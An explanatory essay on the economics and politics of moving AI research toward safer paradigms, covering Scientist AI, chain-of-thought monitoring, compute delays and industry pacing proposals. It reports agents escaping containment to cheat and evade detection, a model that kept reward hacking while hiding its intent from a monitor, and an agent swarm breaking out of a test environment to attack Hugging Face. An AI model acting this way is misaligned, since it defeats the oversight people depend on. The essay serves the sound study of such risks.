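Architecture A is worth 2 to 2.5 times as much to its scientists as architecture B, so scientists move to A until crowding reduces each one's share. How many move depends on how the number of scientists affects the chance of success. If that chance is half the square root of an architecture's share of the scientists, Gans's equations put about 84 percent of them on A after a single piece of luck.

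This happens even though everyone in the model can switch fields and use last round's advances freely. Real researchers face the costs of switching that Myers measured among biologists. They may also crowd into the leading field more than its merits justify, because a scientist who joins A considers only the average chance of success there and ignores how much leaving B hurts it. Gans attributes this result to the economists Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani.

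Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017), as summarized by Klinger and colleagues, found that competition between firms also distorts research when discoveries build on one another. Firms race toward the work that is most profitable in the short term and neglect lines with larger benefits later. They would tend to neglect a new AI paradigm that needed ten years of unprofitable work.

By the same arithmetic, a government or philanthropic funder would have to multiply the reward for working on B by between 2 and 2.5 to make scientists divide evenly again. If B then caught up, the two architectures would offer equal rewards and the support could end. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, similarly found that temporary taxes and research subsidies can redirect energy innovation toward clean technology, provided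 it is a close enough substitute for dirty technology. It also found that waiting makes the eventual transition longer. For AI, being a close enough substitute would mean that a safer paradigm could do most of the same work.

Collingridge's timing problem applies here too. Gans, citing Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), writes that the use of AI may be hard to scale back once it has developed along one path. For this reason, some economists call for regulation before the harms are clear.

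Gans is skeptical, because in his model people find out whether an architecture is harmful only by using it. Even if A turns out to be harmful, moving scientists to B may be a mistake, since B could be harmful too. He assumes that the harm, δ, is larger than the benefit of one advance, Δ, but no larger than the benefit of two, so one more advance could make A worth using despite the harm. The regulator should favor A if the probability that B is harmful exceeds (δ − Δ)/δ, which is one third when the harm is one and a half times the benefit of one advance.

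He also finds that liability, which makes developers pay for harm after it happens, often works better than banning research or use. Developers who expect to pay will consider possible harm when they choose what to work on.

Both conclusions depend on the assumption that enough progress will outweigh the harm. That is reasonable for a technology that causes pollution or accidents, but people who fear losing control of AI reject it. They think further advances in the same architecture would increase the harm, and that no company could pay for the damage. They can still accept the model's explanation of why so many scientists work on the leading technology, but not its argument for putting even more research into it.

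### What AI-assisted research does to the lead

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which could either strengthen the dominant paradigm or make others easier to try. So far, studies have mostly measured their effect on work with existing methods. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Those with the newer model worked about 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

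METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic itself. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explained about 80 percent of the acceleration. The 1.9 figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

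The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's own measurements, published in November 2026. Between March and October, the share of tasks that AI agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those that would take four to eight hours. Part of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from improvements in the agents.

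A change of paradigm depends more on where new ideas come from. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. The researchers it interviewed for the November report said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that agents had helped generate important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those insights concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the agents were still improving the dominant method.

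That method may now be improving much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A rival paradigm would have to improve even faster to catch up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Broader indexes of AI capability show no matching acceleration. METR researchers have suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use multiple pieces of output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

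AI assistance could still help outsiders with the software side of Hooker's lottery. OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at fixing research infrastructure, and requests for human help in one of its main support channels have fallen. A small group might use the same agents to write the code that an unusual design needs to run well on GPUs. However, OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day. Ten people who matched that for 250 working days would spend $6 million, twice the upper end of the usual budget for one of the NIH competitions that Myers studied.

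A new approach also needs more than code. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) observes that experiments per researcher in OpenAI's charts had nearly leveled off while the use of agents rose sharply. One likely reason is that experiments need compute. Groups outside the large companies have far less of it. Agents also seem weakest at research with no fixed goal, where a new paradigm would need them most. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports tentative evidence that they still struggle with such work. For now, AI assistance probably favors the dominant paradigm, although agents that could do open-ended research would weaken this conclusion.

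### How paradigms have changed before

The rise of deep learning is evidence that a dominant paradigm can be replaced. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic, or rule-based, systems. Governments supported that choice. Japan's Fifth Generation project built computers for logic programming, while Thinking Machines, an American company with a more unusual design, went bankrupt after it lost its military research funding.

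Neural networks overtook symbolic systems without anyone planning it. A minority of researchers had kept working on neural networks, so the algorithms were ready when suitable chips appeared. Video game buyers had paid for the development of those chips. Ever deeper networks then achieved large gains on ImageNet, a public benchmark for image recognition, in 2011, 2012 and 2015. The benchmark let outsiders prove their case to skeptics, and investment followed.

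Governments have also forced changes of technology. Gans describes how they moved industry away from freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and from leaded petrol. In both cases the replacement cost more at the time, and regulation encouraged research to improve it before requiring its use. Switching from petrol to electric cars was harder. Scientists knew by the 1950s that petrol engines polluted more than electric ones, but drivers began to switch in large numbers only recently. Refrigerator makers had to replace one chemical, whereas electric cars needed new engines, batteries and charging stations. A new AI paradigm would likewise be harder to adopt if it required new chips and software than if it could use what companies already have.

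Researchers change direction quickly within the present paradigm. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's perplexity figures that almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's pretraining then began to improve again. OpenAI did not need a new kind of chip or new customers to make these changes.

The Decoder reports that a growing number of AI researchers consider the language-model approach a dead end and want new architectures. To win over the rest of the field, they will need a result as convincing as deep learning's results on ImageNet. Unless their approach needs far less compute or succeeds at something today's models do badly, such a result will be harder to get now, because they have to compete with models trained in enormous data centers. Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher quoted by Klinger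 and colleagues, took heart from backpropagation, which succeeded after long neglect. He hoped in 2017 that his and his students' work might do the same, "but it might take another couple decades."

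## Can the field be moved to a safer kind of AI?

A safer paradigm may start with a handicap that other new paradigms don't have, because its methods may be less capable, more expensive or slower than the best unrestricted method. Proposals for safer AI differ widely in the likely size of this handicap and in how much of the present paradigm they would keep.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is working on one of the most ambitious replacements. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, won the Turing Award for helping develop deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the main danger to agency, the pursuit of goals through action, rather than to intelligence. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals. Scientists could use it for research, and it could also check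 actions proposed by AI agents, which plan and act on their own.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that current training methods can produce unwanted goals in two ways. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as the wish to survive. Later training rewards the answers that users approve of, which can encourage flattery or deception. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

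Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a new system in which software would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. The sentence "this drug cures malaria" on a web page would become a record that a certain author wrote it on a certain date, which is true whether or not the drug works. Only direct measurements, finished computations and proofs would count as facts.

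A neural network called the Predictor would then estimate the probability that a statement is true, given those records. It would have to estimate whether the drug really works, because the answer helps explain why people wrote what they did. A second component, the Explainer, would generate intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor would give each a probability too.

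Separate code, the guardrail, would decide whether to release an answer. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm, where the odds are the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

withhold the answer if log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

Suppose releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 to 2 percent. The natural log-odds of harm would rise by about 0.70, so a threshold α of 0.5 would block the answer. People would have to choose the threshold and define the harm.

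The central safety requirement is that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. The Predictor may forecast that publishing a poll will change an election, but training must not favor versions of it whose forecasts push voters one way. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one step up or down at a time, partly in response to published predictions. A Predictor that met their condition could not steer the number toward +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard toward −10. The condition doesn't rule out all steering, though, because the Predictor could still steer the number toward zero, whose opposite is also zero.

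They then bound the risk that training goes wrong anyway. They group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training and show that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a million, the risk would be at most one in a million, but these values are invented and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious disaster would require many coordinated underestimates of harm, which random errors would almost never produce. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training pushes Predictors toward harm. The formula follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on both expectations being right.

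Even if they are right, the bound does not cover misuse of the system, mistakes caused by missing data, or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a related difficulty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system treats as most probable. Developers cannot see honesty directly, so they might reward truthful answers in the hope of getting honest ones. But a system can learn to answer truthfully in training and still answer dishonestly in new situations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved this problem, since a network might hold information that it never puts into words. But they argue that a dangerous system would still have to keep up a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, which brings the argument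 back to *C* and *R*.

Ordinary language models may already have one of the properties that LawZero wants. A Scientist AI could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. This is the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Suppose a news source has a 70 percent chance of being careful, and its report is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful and 40 percent likely if the source is careless. The report then has a 75 percent chance of being true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models problems like this and asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that a model could not see its earlier answers.

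Without any of LawZero's training, the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own calculations by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Smaller models did worse when a claim depended on several linked facts and the evidence was purely verbal. On those problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 was off by 0.80 log-odds, or about 19 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

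A deceptive system could give consistent probabilities too, so Potash's result doesn't make Scientist AI redundant, but it does weaken the case for switching to it for consistency alone. Within every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so developers could use the same test to find unreliable answers from the models they already have.

LawZero has raised money faster than it has produced evidence. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*) and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). In February 2026, a Government of Canada announcement named LawZero's work only as a possible area of cooperation with Germany (*Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). By September,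 the two countries had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), which will pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

That is a large sum for safety research, but Anthropic's future spending commitments are thousands of times larger. Bengio is also trying to recruit people from the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses researchers he trained and others who learned from his work.

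Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The July paper specifies what the software for separating facts from claims must do, but gives no finished algorithm. Nobody can yet use a working example to estimate what developers would give up for the safety of Scientist AI.

### Mathematical guarantees

Engineers sometimes prove that a design meets its requirements instead of relying on tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends this idea to AI systems. The approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave, and a safety specification, which defines what must not happen. A verifier then checks the system against both and produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification.

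For an AI system that runs a chemical plant, the world model would describe how temperature and pressure respond to each valve, and the specification would set a maximum pressure. The verifier might prove that the chance of exceeding that limit is below one in a million a year, but the proof applies only to the model of the plant. If a valve can stick in a way the model leaves out, the real risk could be much higher. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

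That requirement is much harder to meet for a general assistant, which may both advise patients and write software, and the specification is harder to write too. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in defining the harms their own guardrail should prevent. They write that a definition of harm that withstood every attempt to find loopholes would arguably solve AI safety by itself.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up a program called Safeguarded AI to put the idea into practice. It planned to hold a competition to choose a dedicated team and fund its machine learning work. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. The program's leaders thought it more likely than not that they would choose no team. They had watched four or five successive frontier models improve,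 and they expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

ARIA moved the effort to the mathematical tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA plans to turn these tools into open infrastructure, with the first applications probably in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in those fields can often write down exactly what a program or chip must do.

This is one of the few cases in which a public funder tried to build the learning component of a safer kind of AI. The dominant paradigm made that component look unnecessary before work on it had properly begun. The program's tools could still make frontier AI safer by checking its output. In Sandbrink and his co-authors' terms, the program has moved from a substitute technology toward a safety technology.

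### Narrow tools and cognitive emulation

Another option is to build tools that each do one job. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't draft an email or plan a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues suggested that developers could similarly limit agents by restricting their knowledge to one field, reducing the range of actions they can take, or letting them plan only a short time ahead.

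Companies and research agencies already pay for useful narrow tools, so these need no special funding, but it is hard to keep customers satisfied with them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents have an economic advantage because a tool that only gives advice must wait for a person to act on it. He also expected agents to learn better because they can choose which information to seek. Frontier companies now sell agents on a large scale, which supports his prediction.

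The boundary between tool and agent is also easy to cross. A general language model only produces text, but a short program can turn that text into commands and feed back the results, which makes the model an agent. Anyone who wanted to keep AI a tool would have to control how people use general models as well as how companies train them.

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London startup with private investors, proposed building AI out of parts that reason in ways people can follow, so that the whole system would have roughly human abilities and limits. Users would then know what it could and could not do. The system would imitate human reasoning without copying a brain.

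A sympathetic commenter on LessWrong guessed that the plan would take 10 to 15 years, while mainstream AI might become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The commenter roughly estimated that finishing in two or three years would require hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and concluded that the plan could succeed only if somebody also delayed dangerous AI. No cognitive emulation has since come close to frontier models in general ability.

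### Keeping the present models' reasoning readable

A much smaller change would keep the present paradigm. Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other programs can read these steps and may find a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They urged developers to measure how readable the reasoning is and to consider this when deciding how to train and release models.

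Developers could unintentionally lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. Future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and training that rewards only the final answer may let written reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Training on the reasoning itself is risky too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

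The best evidence on whether AI models' reasoning has stayed readable comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025. Most of the frontier models they tested were fairly but not perfectly readable, and further training by trial and error had not made them much less so. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses modestly more compute.

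So the property that the researchers wanted to protect was still largely intact at the end of 2025. That doesn't prove that every company followed their advice, and a company could stop following it without outsiders noticing. In November 2026, the UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed independent verification of safety claims and controls on training among the gaps in regulation.

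### Must the safer technology be competitive?

Some people on LessWrong doubt that anyone can steer AI toward a fundamentally different and safer paradigm. They argue that each developer gains from using the most capable technology while the harm falls on everyone, so a substitute that is even slightly less capable will attract few users. They think people who hope to change the paradigm overestimate their influence and should instead make the existing technology safer, reduce the damage it does, or regulate it.

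One of them gives the example of billiard balls. Inventors were partly trying to save elephants, but plastic replaced ivory because it was far cheaper. A safer AI paradigm might win in the same way, but the change would then be due mostly to ordinary market forces.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with the skeptics and asked what better strategy they had. He argued that people know roughly how much an AI experiment of a given size costs, so the problem is raising the money, and that a strong safety case might persuade funders to provide it. LawZero's government funding partly supports his argument. But funders can know what a training run costs without knowing whether an untested method will work at that scale.

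The two sides also disagreed about solar power, which many governments supported to replace fossil fuels. A skeptic noted that solar supplied only about 2 percent of the world's energy and doubted that subsidies had made much difference. Another participant replied that renewables had grown to about 40 percent in the European Union. The skeptic objected that this figure was for electricity, which is only part of energy use.

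Market share is a poor test of what the subsidies did because it doesn't measure how much they lowered the price. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) calculated how much different factors, such as a solar panel's efficiency and the price of silicon, contributed to the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research mattered most over the whole period, and after 2001 larger factories became almost as important.

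They concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key role, because growing demand gave companies a reason to build those factories and pay for research. One such policy, Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, guaranteed solar producers a fixed price for 20 years, when they could not compete without help. New solar plants are now among the cheapest sources of electricity in much of the world.

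Solar power shows that deliberate support can turn an uncompetitive technology into a competitive one, so the skeptics are wrong if they deny this. They are right that solar had to become competitive before it could spread widely without subsidies. That took about half a century from the first practical solar cells in the 1950s, and solar still supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024.

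Solar had two advantages that a safer AI paradigm may lack. While the sun shines, a solar panel can run a refrigerator as well as a coal plant can, but a system that only predicts cannot do an agent's job. Coal power also improved slowly while solar caught up. Frontier AI is improving very fast, so a safer method would have to improve even faster to catch up.

### How far behind would a safer method be?

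A simple calculation shows how much a safety cost matters. Suppose that a safer method needs *k* times as much compute as the unrestricted method to reach the same capability, and that the compute available to developers grows *g*-fold a year. The safer method catches up with today's frontier after *t* years, when *gᵗ* = *k*. Therefore:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

As an illustration, take *k* = 10 and *g* = 4. The delay is 1.66 years, or about 20 months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its estimate in early 2026 for the world's total stock of AI computing capacity was lower, at about 3.3-fold, which would make the delay 23 months. The values of *k* in this table are hypothetical:

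| Extra compute needed (*k*) | Delay if *g* = 3.3 | Delay if *g* = 4 | Delay if *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 2 times | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 100 times | 46 months | 40 months | 34 months |

The delay doesn't shrink with time unless *k* does. By the time the safer method matches today's frontier, the unrestricted method will have had another 20 months of progress.

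Algorithmic progress would shorten the delay. If better algorithms also cut the compute both methods need for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the delay becomes ln 10 / (ln 4 + ln 3) years, or about 11 months. A group with a smaller budget would be further behind. With a hundredth of the leader's compute and a method that needs ten times as much, it would trail by ln 1,000 / ln 4 years, or about five years.

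Followers in AI trail the leaders by months rather than years, so few companies could absorb a 20-month delay. By the same formula, a company with a lead of *L* years could use a safer method that needs up to *k* = *gᴸ* times as much compute without falling behind its closest rival. If compute grows fourfold a year, a six-month lead allows for a method that needs twice the compute, and a three-month lead allows for one that needs 1.4 times as much.

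A company could therefore afford readable reasoning, or a second model that checks the first, if either added less than half to its compute bill. It could not afford a tenfold increase unless its rivals accepted the same increase or someone else covered the extra cost. The calculation also assumes that extra compute can close the gap in capability, but a Predictor cannot do an agent's job while it remains only a Predictor, however much compute it uses.

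### Who could make up the difference?

A law could remove the less safe method from the market. If a regulator required developers to show evidence of safety before release, and only the safer method could provide it, customers would have no faster alternative to buy. They would still lose 20 months of progress, but the delay would no longer put the safer company at a disadvantage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named safety evidence before release as another gap, along with liability and the power to stop a dangerous system.

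Liability leaves the choice to the developer but changes the price. A company that expects to pay for damage will prefer the safer method if

(*k* − 1) × cost of the ordinary method < reduction in the chance of harm × damages

Suppose the ordinary method costs $1 billion and the safer one needs ten times as much compute, an extra $9 billion. If the safer method lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, it is worth the money to a company only if a disaster would make the company liable for more than $900 billion. Few companies could pay that much, and a company has little reason to care about damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. If the safer method needs only 1.5 times as much compute (*k* = 1.5), the damages need to exceed only $50 billion. Liability, which Gans favors over bans, is therefore better at making companies adopt cheap safeguards than at making them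 change paradigm. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk.

Buyers might pay more for safety if they could recognize it. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes a planned Canadian certificate to help people identify trustworthy AI products. A hospital or bank might prefer a certified system because an error could harm its own patients or customers. Such buyers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, the weakness Nielsen identified in the safety loop.

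LawZero's first intended product avoids much of this problem. Be Giant reports that the product will monitor agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. Customers could buy it without giving up the agents they already use, and the added cost of safety would be roughly the cost of running the check. But a successful guardrail would increase demand for agents by making them safer. The form of Scientist AI that is easiest to sell may therefore strengthen the approach that Bengio wants to replace.

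Governments could also copy the German solar law. LawZero's grant pays for research, whereas the solar law guaranteed producers an income while their product was still too expensive to compete. A government could promise to buy certified AI systems for its hospitals and tax offices, even if they cost more or did less than the best unrestricted ones. This would give a new paradigm its first customers and a chance to lower *k*, but it wouldn't stop companies from selling unrestricted systems to everyone else.

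## Can AI companies slow down together?

A company that delays a model or pays for a costly safeguard falls behind only if its rivals carry on. If the leading companies all slowed by the same amount, each could keep its place in the market. But each would then have a reason to speed up again, because it would gain the most from getting ahead while the others were holding back.

### The race as a game

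Grace puts numbers on this problem with an imaginary arms race. Two players each decide whether to build weapons, which costs one unit. A player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. The same payoffs can stand for two AI companies that either race or hold back. In each cell, the first number is the company's result and the second is its rival's:

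| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **Company races** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, since it yields 9 rather than 0 if the rival holds back and −1 rather than −10 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and lose one unit each, although both would have done better if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

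Grace argues that the table is a poor description of AI if the technology could destroy the people who build it. She adds a 50 percent chance that building it ruins both players, whoever built it, at a cost of ten units each. The average results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Company races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now each company does best by doing what the other does. If each expects the other to hold back, neither gains by racing alone, so they need assurance of each other's restraint more than they need punishment for racing.

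Her payoffs also show how much the best choice depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0. If the rival races, racing is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10. A company should therefore always race if *p* is below 45 percent, copy its rival if *p* is between 45 and 90 percent, and never race if *p* is above 90 percent, though few people who run AI companies would put the risk that high.

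Grace made these numbers up, and she points out that human extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from a disaster is 100 units instead of ten, racing alone stops being worthwhile once *p* passes about 8 percent, which is within the range that the median researcher gave in her surveys. But against a rival that is already racing, the threshold stays at 90 percent, because the rival may cause the disaster anyway and a company that holds back only gives up its ten units.

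That conclusion assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each company that races adds an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, so that two racers create a 19 percent chance. A company now does slightly better by holding back, even if its rival races. It can expect to lose 19 units (9 to the rival and 10 for the risk), compared with 20 if it also races (1 for building and 19 for the risk). At a 5 percent risk per company, racing is better again. Two companies with the same interests could therefore choose differently because one estimates the risk at 5 percent and the other at 10.

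A company may also do better by slowing down if its rival can use its safety research. In one of Grace's examples, AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. A rival that wins also has a 5 percent chance of spoiling the result even if its AI behaves well. The company can race, with a 50 percent chance of winning, or put all its effort into safety and certainly lose. If it chooses safety, the rival gets half the benefit of its safety work. If we assume for simplicity that this benefit halves the rival's first two risks, and score a good future as 100 and anything else as zero, racing has an expected score of about 84 and safety work about 88.

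This result holds only if the company cares about the outcome for everyone, even when it loses, and the rival uses the research. A company that doubts either condition has the usual incentive to race.

More rivals usually make restraint harder. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that differ in skill and choose how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team builds the AI, and disaster is more likely if that team took less care. They found that adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, better information can raise it too, because a team that knows how close its rivals are knows how much safety it has to give up to beat them. This suggests that asking AI companies to publish how capable their models are could make a race more dangerous.

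### From an open letter to company plans

The best-known early attempt to slow the race was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

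By July 2026, employees of AI companies were making the request themselves. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government for the tools to slow down rather than for an immediate slowdown, arguing that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge is valuable in itself when each side does best by copying the other.

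The issue became more urgent after an accident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In early September, Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. OpenAI disclosed at the same time that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its human researchers.

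Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, after concluding that AI systems were speeding up their own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have happened at any frontier company. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now had models worth studying.

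His rivals answered the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed early that afternoon that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the replies included a date or a limit.

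President Trump pushed back against a slowdown, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and his administration did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. On September 29, AI executives met him in Washington, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

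Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. Pachocki published his own proposal on November 22. He wanted companies to accept common limits on their models' capabilities, based partly on perplexity.

Two essays followed on November 30. Amodei proposed a five-part law and announced several delays at Anthropic. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

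In five months, company leaders went from asking for tools to proposing specific ones. The main proposals are to have evaluators work inside the companies, limit how fast AI systems can improve other AI systems, and cap AI capabilities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei's plan would give these evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. They would test finished models, examine how the company trains them, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

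Evaluators can slow AI research only indirectly, by letting one company learn that another is really holding back. This matters most when each company would hold back if it could be sure the others would too. Evaluators could also help with the information problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, since they can confirm that a company is keeping a promise without publishing how far ahead it is.

Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

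Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubts that this will work without the government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that banks have supervisors on site because the law requires it and backs the requirement with the threat of large fines. He also expects evaluators to lose their independence over time. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for one. If evaluators are paid as much as the company's staff, the money will probably come from someone with a stake in the company. He compares the situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

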